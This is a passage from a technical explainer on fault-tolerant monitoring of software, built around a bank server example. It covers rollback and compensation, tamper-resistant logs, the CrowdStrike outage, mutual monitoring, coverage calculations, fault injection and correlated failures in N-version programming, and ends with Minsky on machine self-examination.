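Both rules assume that the monitor can detect the error when it reads the event. If the error goes undetected for a month because the record is incomplete, every recent checkpoint may contain it, so the lag has to include that month.

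Being able to undo changes also slows the program before anything has gone wrong. *Survivor* (2019) describes a system that restores services after an intrusion. Its monitoring added 1.1% to the time it took to build Linux from source, but 23.7% to the time it took to unpack the source, which creates many files. In one test, the overhead came from opening files for writing. An earlier system, SHELF, added 8% and 65% to the same two tasks. Programs that Survivor wasn't protecting also ran 0.6% to 4.5% slower. A bank's server changes data constantly, so protecting it would probably add overhead closer to the figure for unpacking than the one for building.

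### Rolling back the account error

At 37 milliseconds, both balances are wrong, but no money has left the bank. The server can recover completely:

1. It stops accepting new requests, and the operating system moves it off the faulty core.
2. It discards the replies that it hasn't yet sent, including the order to pay out $80 and the message confirming the transfer.
3. It restores the checkpoint from 10 milliseconds, with $500 in A and $100 in B.
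4. It takes the requests received since then from the log and repeats them in their original order. The withdrawal now leaves $420 in A, and the server refuses the transfer because $450 is too much.
5. When the monitor has checked the new results, the server pays out the $80 and sends the customer a refusal of the transfer.

Repeating the requests could send some replies twice. At 10,000 updates a second, the server handled about 20 other requests between the checkpoint and the bad subtraction. Those requests passed their checks, and the server sent the replies before the alarm. The second run will produce the same replies again, and some may be orders to pay out cash. The log must therefore mark each reply that has left the machine so that the server doesn't send it again. As in segment replay, the log must also supply clock readings and other inputs that would otherwise change.

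The server repeats about 270 updates to correct two accounts. It could instead record which balances depend on which, as Speck does for files and processes, and repair only A and B. Recovery would be faster, but the server would have to record dependencies for every update, including the vast majority that are correct. Repeating 270 updates takes about 27 milliseconds at the normal rate, and a working server would rarely need to do it, so repeating them all is probably better for this bank. The case for recording dependencies would be stronger if the lag were several minutes or if errors were frequent.

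### When the money has already left

Now suppose the server doesn't wait for the monitor, and account B is at another bank. By the time the alarm comes, the customer has taken the $80 in cash and the other bank has received the $450.

If the server restores the old checkpoint and repeats the requests, it will refuse the transfer and show $420 in account A. This corrects the arithmetic, but the $450 has already been paid, so the new balance is also wrong and the bank's books no longer record the payment.

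The server instead has to count both payments, which makes the balance 500 − 80 − 450 = −30. The customer now owes the bank $30. The bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the transfer, collect the $30 from the customer, or accept the loss. Engineers call an action that offsets an earlier one *compensation*. Unlike a rollback, compensation can fail, for example because the recipient has already withdrawn the money and closed the account.

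Compensation also needs a list of every payment sent, with its amount and destination, and the server must store this list where a rollback can't erase it. If the list were part of the checkpoint, restoring the state from 10 milliseconds would remove both payments from it, and nobody at the bank would know the money was missing.

Waiting before the payment avoids all this. A customer at a cash machine won't notice a delay of 25 milliseconds, and other customers needn't wait at all. With a monitor like Parallaft, which may take several seconds to find an error, the bank might hold only large payments and risk an occasional loss on small ones.

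## Protecting the record and the monitor

Holding a payment until the monitor has checked it helps only if the record is accurate and the monitor is working. A hardware fault seldom corrupts the record in a way that hides the fault, but an intruder will try to alter the record to hide the break-in. If the account server stores its events in a buffer in its own memory, an intruder who takes over the server through a memory bug can change old events as easily as the server can add new ones. If the monitor is a few milliseconds behind, the intruder may erase the traces of the break-in before the monitor reads them.

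Many monitoring systems have this weakness. Kleftogiorgos and colleagues list five software systems that send events to another core through shared memory, and rate none of them as safe from tampering. In-line checks can have the same problem. The shadow stack that the Clang compiler adds to programs keeps its list of return addresses in the program's own memory, where an attacker may be able to change it.

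An intrusion monitor needs three protections. The monitored program must be able to add to the record but not change or delete what is already there. The monitor must run where the program can't access it. And the system must raise an alarm if the monitor stops reporting, because an intruder who can't falsify the record may try to shut the monitor down.

### Records that a program can only add to

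A compromised server can send false events, so it may seem odd to trust any record it writes. What makes the record useful is the order in which things happen. The server starts out sound, and its code is read-only, so until the takeover it runs every recording instruction that the compiler added. HerQules, the security monitor that holds programs at system calls, relies on a report that the server sends just before the takeover:

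1. The server stores the address of a function in memory and reports that address to the monitor.
2. An intruder uses a memory bug to overwrite the stored address. This produces no event.
3. The server loads the address in order to call the function, and reports what it has loaded.
4. The server jumps to the intruder's address. From here on, the intruder controls what the server reports.
5. The monitor reaches the report from step 3, finds that it doesn't match the one from step 1, and raises an alarm.

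After step 4, the intruder can add any number of false events but can't withdraw the report from step 3, provided that the channel to the monitor is append-only. Chen, Lim and colleagues compared the time that several channels take to send one event:

| Channel | Can the program change events it has sent? | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Yes | 12 ns |
| Message queue in the operating system | No | 146 ns |
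| Socket | No | 346 ns |
| HerQules, with an add-on card | No | 102 ns |
| HerQules, with a new processor instruction | No | 2 ns |

The operating system's queue is slow because every message needs a system call. Programmers usually reduce the delay by collecting events and sending them in one block, as Dynascope did, but an intruder could alter the events before they were sent. The proposed instruction avoids the system call by appending each event to a protected region of memory. No commercial processor has the instruction, which would need two new registers and some extra circuitry in every core.

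Complete protection also requires reporting more events. The fastest version of HerQules, which slows programs by a factor of about 1.15, hides return addresses in a part of memory that attackers are unlikely to find, instead of reporting them. A version that reports every return address stopped all the attacks in a standard test suite, but programs ran at 55% of their normal speed, a slowdown of about 1.8.

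SIDECAR's record is also append-only, and SIDECAR needs only chips already on sale. However, Chen, Lim and colleagues object that it relies on Intel tracing hardware that was designed to measure performance and can lose events. SIDECAR did lose some when it reported every memory access. For a security monitor, a lost event may be as harmful as an erased one, so SIDECAR is better suited to rules that need few events, such as checks on calls.

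### When the intruder controls the operating system

SIDECAR's designers assume that the intruder can't take over the operating system, which has access to the event buffer and the monitor. Security researchers have known since at least 1974 that attackers can use software flaws to tamper with a system's own logs. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) examined how well current logs withstand an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

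They collected 164 published programs that exploit flaws in the Linux kernel, none of them written to avoid logging, and listed the system calls each one makes. They then compared these lists with seven sets of logging rules, taken from security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier research. The best set covered, on average, only 15.4% of an exploit's system calls. Five of the seven covered none of the calls in more than 40% of the exploits. Rules based on the payment card industry's standard, which a bank might well use, did worst and missed every call in 122 of the 164 exploits.

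Gandhi and colleagues compared lists and did not test whether an analyst could recognise the attacks. Ordinary programs make many of the same calls, so logging a call from an attack doesn't amount to detecting the attack, but one unusual call may be enough to reveal it. The exploits with no logged calls are therefore stronger evidence than the averages, because they leave an analyst nothing to examine.

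Together, the exploits used 146 different system calls, so Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a system must log every call. Linux's standard logger, Auditd, is too slow for this. Memcached took 261% longer to run when Auditd logged every call.

Log entries can also remain exposed for too long. HardLog, the best earlier system, secured a few kinds of entry immediately but could take up to 15 milliseconds to secure the others. On Gandhi and colleagues' machine, a simple attack needed about 5 milliseconds to load and overwrite data at a known place in memory. Other systems seal their entries with cryptographic codes, which can reveal that someone has changed the log but can't restore missing entries.

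Their remedy, OmniLog, secures each entry before the call it describes can take effect:

1. A program makes a system call. The operating system writes a short log entry and passes it to a guard, a small trusted program with more privileges than the operating system.
2. The guard copies the entry into memory that the operating system can't reach.
3. The operating system carries out the call.
4. Later, a separate trusted component moves the entries to a drive that is also out of the operating system's reach.

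An intruder might try to wipe the entries in step 2 by restarting the machine, so the guard intercepts any restart and saves the entries first. As with HerQules, the operating system reports accurately until the intruder takes over, and by then the intruder can't tamper with the entries that describe the attack.

On an Intel machine, OmniLog took 5,324 processor cycles, or about a microsecond, to create and protect an entry. Auditd's method took 8,001 cycles to create an entry without protecting it. OmniLog saves time by storing raw numbers instead of readable text, which also shrinks a typical entry from more than 300 bytes to fewer than 70. Across eight applications, OmniLog increased running time by an average of 3.2% on an Arm board and 3.6% on the Intel machine, compared with about 29% for Auditd.

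On the Intel machine, the database SQLite slowed down much more than the average. It made more than 550,000 system calls a second on each core without logging, but only about 295,000 with OmniLog, which suggests that it took nearly twice as long to do the same work. A bank's database might be closer to SQLite than to the average.

OmniLog preserves evidence but doesn't analyze it, so someone still has to read the log. Entries recorded after an intruder takes over can't be trusted, because the intruder controls what the operating system reports. If the protected drive fills up, the machine halts until an administrator retrieves the log. Gandhi and colleagues had not yet built the retrieval function into their prototypes.

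### Treating silence as an alarm

A monitor that has found nothing wrong looks the same as one that has stopped, unless it regularly signals that it is working. In the bank example, the monitor could publish the number of the last event it has checked, and the server would pay out cash only after that number had reached the withdrawal's event. If the number stopped rising, payments would stop and a simple watchdog timer would alert an operator.

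HerQules applies the same principle at every system call, so an intruder who kills the monitor also stops the program.

A bug in the monitor can then interrupt the bank's service, as can a bug in any check that a program waits for. The designer can limit the harm by letting the server answer balance enquiries while payments wait for the monitor to restart. This works only if the rest of the machine keeps running when the monitor crashes.

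### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike's security monitor, Falcon, crashed Windows computers it was protecting. Falcon looks for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the kernel. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it runs there so that it can observe new processes and file changes across the whole system, block malicious ones, and start early enough to catch malware that runs before any ordinary program. But reading invalid memory in the kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas if an ordinary process makes the same mistake, the operating system can end only that process.

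CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules, which are data, not program code. One type of rule, introduced in February 2024, had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first, because every rule of this type, in testing and in service, accepted anything in the 21st field, and Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values, reached invalid memory and crashed Windows.

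CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules before release approved the faulty one because it was also written as if Falcon would supply 21 values. Falcon didn't check whether the 21st value existed before reading it. CrowdStrike also didn't release such rules in stages, though doing so could have exposed the problem on a small group of machines.

*Microsoft Boosts Device Security With Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that millions of commercial devices crashed and that the downtime cost customers billions of dollars. According to CrowdStrike, the number of Windows machines connected to its service ten days later was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks, begun to release rules in stages, and let customers control when they receive them.

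Microsoft has changed how security companies release updates and where their monitors can run. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that companies in Microsoft's security partnership programme must now release updates gradually and watch for problems as they do. That month, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private test of a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*.

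With the new platform, Windows itself collects events about files, processes and system settings and passes them to the security product, which can have Windows block an action. Windows has ways to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow in early 2027.

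The change reduces the danger but doesn't yet remove it. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that Falcon will keep some code in the kernel. In 2024, the company argued that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could run without kernel code. Even outside the kernel, a monitor like Falcon could stop a business if the machine needed the monitor's approval to work.

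### Who monitors the monitor?

A designer can add a second monitor to catch faults in the first, and a third to check the second, but nothing checks the last monitor in the chain, and it can fail like the others.

*Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) describes a solution that Kennedy developed with the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman in 2002 and 2003. They arranged the monitors in a circle instead of stacking them in a tower. In the simplest version, two monitors each check the main program and the other monitor. They have to run at the same time, because if each had to wait for the one before it to finish, a single failure could prevent all the later checks from running.

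Kennedy and Sloman tried the idea in a simulated world called Treasure. A vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and if the total falls too low, the system "dies". The vehicle's control software consists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Its record is a list of the rules it has recently used, and each monitor learns which patterns of rules go with which activities.

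The monitors learn what is normal in three phases:

1. **Learning about the main program.** The vehicle works in a protected environment, and both monitors learn the patterns of its normal operation.
2. **Learning about each other.** The experimenter allows attacks on the main program only. The monitors take turns. While one detects and repairs the damage, the other records the rules it uses and builds a model of how a healthy monitor behaves.
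3. **Working under attack.** Attacks can now strike any part of the system, including the monitors. If one monitor departs from the behaviour that the other has learned, the other repairs it.

The second phase is necessary because a monitor behaves differently when it is making a repair, and a partner that had never seen it make one might mistake the repair for a fault. The training includes only repairs of the main program, so the method assumes that a monitor repairs another monitor in much the same way. Kennedy considers this assumption reasonable because the same code makes both kinds of repair.

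During operation, a monitor treats some rules as having failed only if their pattern is unusual and the vehicle's situation has unexpectedly worsened. It then replaces the faulty part with a trusted backup copy. Requiring both signs should prevent some false alarms, but a monitor may not react to an attack until the attack has done visible harm, which would be too late for a bank that had already paid out the cash.

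#### When monitors disagree

If two monitors each report that the other is faulty, their reports don't show which one is right, just as comparing two cores in lockstep doesn't show which one made a mistake. Kennedy suggests that the first monitor to decide should signal the others not to act, so that they don't undo one another's repairs. But if an intruder controls one monitor, it may act first and do a lot of damage. Kennedy therefore turns to majority voting for hostile settings. The method also worked with three monitors, each checking the other two, though training was more complicated because the monitors also had to learn what normal voting looked like.

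Voting helps most when the monitors fail independently. If each of three monitors gives a wrong verdict with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* = 1%, this is about 0.03%, or one case in 3,400. The gain disappears if the monitors all fail for the same reason. Three copies of Falcon on one machine would all have received the faulty rule, so a vote among them could not have prevented the crash. Kennedy similarly argues that a monitor can't usefully question another's judgement if both rely on the same model and methods, so at least one has to work differently.

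#### What the simulation showed

Kennedy and Sloman injected faults into the vehicle's perception and into the monitors, and the system detected and repaired them. This shows that software can learn to recognise and repair a fault in its own monitor without needing another monitor above each one. The result gives little evidence of how reliable the method would be on a real computer. Kennedy's account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and Kennedy acknowledges that extending the training to large real-world systems is still a significant challenge.

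The circle also depends on intact backup copies and a safe environment during the first phase, but it checks neither. An intruder who altered the backups could use every repair to attack the system again.

### A monitor small enough to verify

Another way to end the regress is to make the last monitor so simple that people can check it thoroughly before it runs. A 1972 study for the US Air Force, led by James Anderson, helped establish this approach by describing a "reference monitor" that must approve every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor, and it must be simple enough to analyze and test completely.

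OmniLog's guard comes fairly close in size, with only 551 lines of code added or changed on Arm and 573 on Intel. But the guard depends on existing firmware on the Arm board and a full hypervisor on the Intel machine, and a flaw in either could expose the log. Gandhi and colleagues assume, without proving it, that this software has no significant bugs. They would prefer a much smaller hypervisor, but found no mature one publicly available for Intel-type machines.

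Even if the guard's code is proved correct, it can still give a wrong result on a defective core, so its work may need to be run again on another core. A program small enough to verify is also limited to simple tasks, such as protecting a log or holding back a payment. It can't judge whether a payment from Lisbon is fraudulent.

The bank can divide the work accordingly. A small guard would keep the record, hold each payment until it was approved, and restart any monitor that stopped responding. Larger monitors would run as ordinary processes and do the difficult checks. If one of them crashed, payments would be late, but the record would survive and the machine would keep running. Microsoft's new platform divides the work in a similar way, although the Windows kernel is far too large to serve as a verified guard.

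For a bank, the evidence for this arrangement is stronger than the evidence for mutual repair, because Gandhi and colleagues measured their guard on real computers running widely used programs. Mutual repair is more useful for a robot in a hostile place where no operator can step in. The bank could still have its larger monitors check one another and use the guard to protect the backup copies they would need for repairs.

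## Measuring whether monitoring has made the system more reliable

Guards, monitors and backup copies can all break, so a bank that installs them has to check whether its service fails less often. That depends mainly on coverage, and a small shortfall in coverage can cancel most of the benefit of extra hardware.

### What a spare is worth

Suppose the bank runs two copies of the account server, either of which can do all the work. If one fails, a monitor should notice and switch it off. Let *R* be the probability that one copy works correctly all day. The service survives the day if both copies work, which has probability *R*². It also survives if exactly one copy fails, which has probability 2*R*(1 − *R*), and the system recovers, which happens with probability *c*. The reliability of the pair is therefore

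*R*² + 2*cR*(1 − *R*).

| Coverage *c* | Reliability of the pair if *R* = 0.9 | Chance that the pair fails if *R* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 | 0.810 | 1 in 500 |

At a coverage of 0.5, the pair is exactly as reliable as a single copy, whatever the value of *R*. Below 0.5, the spare makes the service less reliable, because two copies have more failures between them than one. The last column shows that good hardware needs better coverage. With perfect coverage, a spare makes the service 1,000 times less likely to fail, but with 99% coverage it is only 48 times less likely.

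Coverage (*c*) here means the chance that the system recovers from a failure, which requires more than detecting it. If the monitor detects 96% of failures and the system recovers from 95% of those, *c* is about 0.91.

The formula assumes that the copies fail independently, that nobody repairs them during the day, that the monitor never switches off a healthy copy, and that both copies work at the start. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, warns about latent faults, which are already present but undetected. Flight computers had to have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per flight, so even a small chance of a latent fault matters. Bavuso recommends searching for faults constantly so that the computer never has to handle two at once.

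Bavuso traces the use of coverage in reliability calculations to a 1967 report by Roth and colleagues. McCluskey, Wakerly and Ogus (1975), in *Center for Reliable Computing*, credit a 1969 paper by Bouricius and colleagues with introducing the coverage factor. Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, considered repairable duplicated systems. In principle, such a system stops only when two faults coincide, but there are usually a few critical faults that can stop it on their own. Arnold showed that even a small number of these may severely reduce reliability.

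A model in *Computer System Analysis* (Sanders, 2006) shows how much coverage can affect the reliability of a pair of servers. If a server fails once every 10,000 hours on average and takes an hour to repair, a pair with perfect coverage would run about 5,000 times as long as a single server before the service failed. Coverage of 99.9% would reduce this to about 450 times, and 99% to about 50.

Adding more spares doesn't solve the problem, because each one makes the circuits for detection and switching more complicated and therefore less reliable, as McCluskey and colleagues explain. They report that most systems should have five spares or fewer if they need to run for less than a tenth of one unit's average lifetime. One of Bavuso's models, however, was too pessimistic about extra modules. It predicted that a flight computer with ten memory modules was more likely to fail than one with eight,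 because it counted any second fault during a recovery as a system failure, and extra modules make a second fault more likely. The real computer could survive many such double faults.

### When shorter lag is worth more than higher coverage

With an asynchronous monitor, recovery also depends on how soon the monitor gives its verdict. Let *e* be the rate of errors, *L* the lag, and *m* the average rate at which one wrong value leads to irreversible outputs, such as cash payments. Payments from unaffected accounts don't count towards *m*.

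Assume the worst about errors that the monitor misses, a share 1 − *c* of the total, and count them all as harmful. An error that it detects does harm only if an irreversible output leaves during the lag. If these outputs occur at random times, the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−*mL*), where exp is the exponential function. Harmful errors therefore occur at a rate of about

*e*[(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − exp(−*mL*))].

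If one processor in 1,000 is defective and each defective one gives a wrong result every 51 days, roughly as Google found, a fleet of 140,000 servers has about 1,000 errors a year. This example assumes that each wrong value leads to an irreversible output once a second on average. The table compares coverage of 0.87 and 0.96, Orthrus's averages with one and four validating cores.

| Lag | Harmful errors a year, coverage 0.87 | Harmful errors a year, coverage 0.96 |
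|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 131 | 41 |
| 100 milliseconds | 213 | 131 |
| 1 second | 680 | 647 |

A monitor with 87% coverage and a lag of 1 millisecond prevents as many harmful errors as one with 96% coverage and a lag of 100 milliseconds. If the lag is one second, raising coverage prevents only 33 harmful errors a year, while cutting the lag to 100 milliseconds prevents 467. At a lag of 1 millisecond, shortening it further would prevent about one error a year, so the bank should then spend its money on coverage.

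In general, raising coverage from *c*₁ to *c*₂ is worth an extra lag of up to ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*m*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rise from 0.87 to 0.96, the limit is about 0.098/*m*. That is 98 milliseconds if irreversible outputs follow once a second and about six minutes if they follow once an hour.

Liu and colleagues found that the number of validating cores hardly affected Orthrus's lag, because a busy validator skips checks instead of letting them queue. Extra cores are therefore worth adding for a data store with a lag of microseconds. If the server holds every irreversible output until its check has passed, the rate of harmful errors falls to *e*(1 − *c*).

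### How false alarms can outnumber real errors

Suppose each of the 140,000 servers makes 10,000 updates a second and the monitor checks every one. That is about 44 million billion checks a year. At one false alarm per billion checks, the monitor would raise about 44 million false alarms a year, or about 121,000 a day. With 96% coverage, it would also raise 960 alarms a year about real errors, so only about one alarm in 46,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 46 trillion checks.

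A single server would have a false alarm on most days but a real error only once in 140 years. If each false alarm led to a ten-second restart, the server would be out of service for about 53 minutes a year.

A second check before any disruptive response, like AEGIS's verifier, can help. If it wrongly confirms one false alarm in a million, the fleet's 44 million false alarms a year fall to 44. This works only if the two checks go wrong for different reasons. If both apply the same mistaken rule, they will produce the same false alarm.

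False alarms of that kind may not appear until someone tries the monitor on large programs. Liao, Ainsworth and Mukhanov (2025), in *A Deep Technical Review of nZDC Fault Tolerance*, examined a published tool that runs each instruction twice and aims for "near-zero silent data corruption". On two standard sets of large programs, they found false alarms, missed errors and crashes, and at first no program ran. After extensive repairs, all but four programs ran, slowed on average by factors of about 2 on one set and 1.6 on the other.

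An alarm can also be correct but useless. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests with temporary faults, replay on small checker cores reported 52% of the faults, compared with 39% for two threads on one core and 34% for full duplication. But 6.2% of the faults caused a crash or a hang under replay, compared with 1.1% with two threads and 0.1% with full duplication. Replay compares all the registers at the end of a segment, so it also reports wrong values that the program would never have used. It also detects errors later, so they have more time to crash the program.

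### Measuring coverage by injecting faults

Real errors are too rare to test a monitor with. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, calculate that a program that runs for one second and uses a megabyte of memory has about one chance in 7.5 trillion of a radiation-type error in that memory. Engineers therefore cause errors deliberately, which is called *fault injection*:

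1. Run the program without a fault and save its output.
2. Choose a moment in the run and a bit of memory.
3. Run the program again, pause it at that moment, flip the bit and let it continue.
4. Record whether the monitor reports an error, the output is wrong, the program crashes, or nothing changes.
5. Repeat with other moments and bits.

Trying every combination for that one-second program would take about 266 million years of processor time. Researchers can reduce the work by choosing combinations at random or by grouping those that must have the same result. For example, if the program writes a value and reads it a second later, the result is the same whenever the bit flips during that second, so one experiment can cover the whole interval.

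The engineer must then weight each result by the length of its interval. In one of Schirmeier and colleagues' examples, eight experiments are enough to determine the outcomes of 108 combinations. If four of them end in failure, simple counting gives a coverage of 50%. But each failure stands for seven combinations, and many of the others are harmless, so the correct figure is 1 − 28/108, or 74%.

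Even a correctly weighted percentage can mislead. Schirmeier and colleagues describe a program that stores the word "Hi" and prints it. It has eight instructions and uses 16 bits of memory, which gives 128 possible faults. Of these, 48 spoil the output, so 62.5% are harmless. Many studies call this share coverage. Adding four instructions that do nothing to the start of the program raises the number of possible faults to 192. Only 48 are still harmful, so "coverage" rises to 75% even though the program is no safer.

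The same thing happened with a real test program called SYNC2, which Schirmeier and colleagues protected with checksums and duplicate data. Its coverage rose from 87.1% to 98.8%. But the protected version took 32 times as long to run, so its data was exposed to faults for much longer, and the number of harmful faults rose almost sixfold. Another program, BIN_SEM2, took about as long to run with protection as without, and its harmful faults fell by a factor of about 1,600. Schirmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the total number of harmful faults over the same job with and without protection.

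### Why injected faults may not resemble real ones

Most injection experiments flip one bit at a time. Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors*, cite studies suggesting that smaller transistors and lower voltages will make particle strikes more likely to corrupt several bits. This raises doubts about what single-bit experiments can prove.

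Where faults are injected also matters. Papadopoulos and colleagues injected them only into registers because they assumed that parity bits or error-correcting codes protect the caches and other large memories. Their figures therefore don't measure the effects of faults in the core's control circuits.

Defective processors are even harder to imitate, because many of them fail only after a particular sequence of instructions. The faults in Orthrus's tests occurred every time, which made them easier to catch by sampling.

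Measuring coverage on real errors has the opposite problem. The errors are realistic, but nobody knows how many the monitor missed, because silent errors leave no trace in system logs, as Dixit and colleagues note. Comparing two detectors can give a rough estimate. At Meta, Ripple caught about three-quarters of the defects that Fleetscanner found. For every 100 defects the two tools found between them, Ripple found 77. If Ripple also caught three-quarters of all defects, the total was about 102, so both tools missed only two or three.

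That estimate assumes that a defect that escapes one tool is no more likely than any other to escape the second. A defect that appears only under rare conditions may well escape both, so the true number is probably higher. Many claims about software that checks other software depend on the same assumption of independence.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a vote decides between the programs' outputs. Hardware parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that software design mistakes may not behave the same way.

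*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs.

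The failures coincided too often to be independent, a result significant at the 99% level. If versions with an average failure rate of 0.07% had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on about 1.5 inputs per million. The actual average was about 40 per million. Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 17, compared with nearly 500 if the versions had failed independently.

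The versions could fail together without containing the same mistake. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many of the faults involved seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. One programmer with more than ten years' professional experience wrote a version whose failures coincided with those of a version by a student at the other university who had no professional experience.

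#### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students argued that the experiment used casual methods, too little testing and too small a problem. They pointed to a later UCLA study of six versions in six programming languages. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't show how often versions fail on the same input, and that they found no sign that the UCLA study had tested this. They added that the 200 acceptance tests came after the programmers' own testing, and that the versions in their own experiment had lower failure rates than the earlier UCLA programs whose rates were known.

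The best evidence for their side is a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities. Its programmers used methods close to those of the later UCLA study, and its results also contradicted independence, but by a smaller margin. Individual versions failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three on 0.02%, about twice the rate that independence would predict, compared with about 27 times in the 1986 experiment. Correlated failure therefore seems to be real, but its size varies a lot. Knight and Leveson said that their own numbers might not apply to other programs.

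The critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. This objection matters more for monitoring than for voting, because a voting system can't give a correct answer in that case, but a monitor that compares two versions would detect the difference and raise an alarm.

#### What this means for a monitor

Suppose the bank's monitor is a second version of the withdrawal program. If the two versions failed independently at the average rate in the 1986 experiment, the monitor would be right in 99.93% of the cases where the server was wrong. The rate at which groups of three failed implies about 98%. The monitor would still be useful, but it would miss nearly 30 times as many errors as independence would predict.

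Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, some of them 3,000 miles apart. A single team that writes both the server and its monitor shares conversations, habits and misunderstandings of the specification, so its monitor will probably miss more of the server's errors. The same concern applies if one language model writes both programs, or if a copy of an AI model judges the original's answers. The bank can't estimate the size of this effect from the 1986 figures, so it would have to run both programs on the same difficult inputs and count how often they fail together.

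Shared causes also include a common power supply, a defective core or a faulty update sent to every machine. If 5% of the server's failures come from something that also disables the monitor, coverage can't exceed 95%. With 95% coverage, the spare in the pair of servers with *R* = 0.999 would make failure about ten times less likely, instead of 1,000 times.

A different kind of check can reduce the overlap. A monitor could confirm that the total of all accounts has fallen by exactly the amount paid out, instead of calculating the new balance again. This wouldn't catch a missing fee, but it doesn't depend on the same withdrawal code.

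Testing can't show whether monitoring has made a system more reliable when the reliability requirements are the most demanding. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at extremely low failure rates. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

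### A checklist for published claims

A claim such as "96% coverage with 4% overhead" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. These questions help to fill the gaps:

1. **What does the coverage figure count?** It may be the share of faults that the monitor detected, the share that did no harm, or the share from which the system recovered. If 30% of injected faults have no effect and the monitor detects 65%, its coverage is 65% of all faults but 93% of those that mattered.
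2. **What kinds of fault did the researchers inject, and where?** A result for single flipped bits in registers says little about software bugs, attacks or a core that fails only when it is hot.
3. **How many faults did they inject?** If a monitor detects all of 1,000 randomly chosen faults, the result supports a coverage of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. That isn't enough to claim 99.99%.
4. **Did total failures fall?** The protected and unprotected versions should do the same job, and the comparison should include the extra time and memory that protection adds.
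5. **Do the coverage and overhead come from the same setup?** Liu and colleagues measured Orthrus's speed with two validating cores, but its coverage was 91% with two cores and 96% with four. They argue that extra cores barely affect speed, which is plausible if those cores would otherwise be idle.
6. **What does the overhead leave out?** In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, full duplication didn't slow the program but used 43% more power and twice the chip area. Running two threads on one core used 15% more power and 6% more area, but duplication was 1.53 times as fast.
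7. **How long is the lag in the worst case?** An average of a few microseconds is little comfort if one check in a thousand takes a second and the program doesn't wait before making payments.
8. **How many false alarms occurred, and in how many checks?** A test with no false alarms in a million checks can't rule out thousands a day on a busy server.
9. **Has anyone else run it on large programs?** The problems with nZDC came to light when other researchers tried to use it.
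10. **What could make the program and the monitor fail together?** The answer should cover the specification, the authors, the hardware and the way updates arrive, and it should include a measurement of joint failures wherever one is possible.

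## AI programs that examine their own reasoning

The bank's monitors check arithmetic, memory accesses and the order of events. A program that judges whether a payment is fraudulent also needs a check on its reasoning. Some AI researchers have argued that the program should do this itself by reading a record of its recent inferences. They expected this to make the program more capable and, in a limited sense, self-aware.

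### Why machines could keep better records than brains

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that self-awareness depends on the mind's records of its own activity. The section *Self-Examination* gives the example of someone who has just smiled and is asked, "Were you aware of it?" To answer truthfully, the person needs some record of what other parts of the mind have just done. Minsky thought humans keep poor records. Signals take time to pass between parts of the mind, so there is no single present state to report. Examining a mental state also changes it, and the brain has too little temporary memory to represent its own activity in much detail.

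Computers have similar problems with lag, the probe effect and full buffers, but engineers can reduce all of them. In a later section of the same chapter, *Losing Track*, Minsky concludes that machines are "potentially capable of far more consciousness than we are", because designers can give them better ways to keep and examine records of what they do. He also warns that a machine with good records won't automatically use them to improve itself, and that a machine that can easily change itself can also easily wreck itself.

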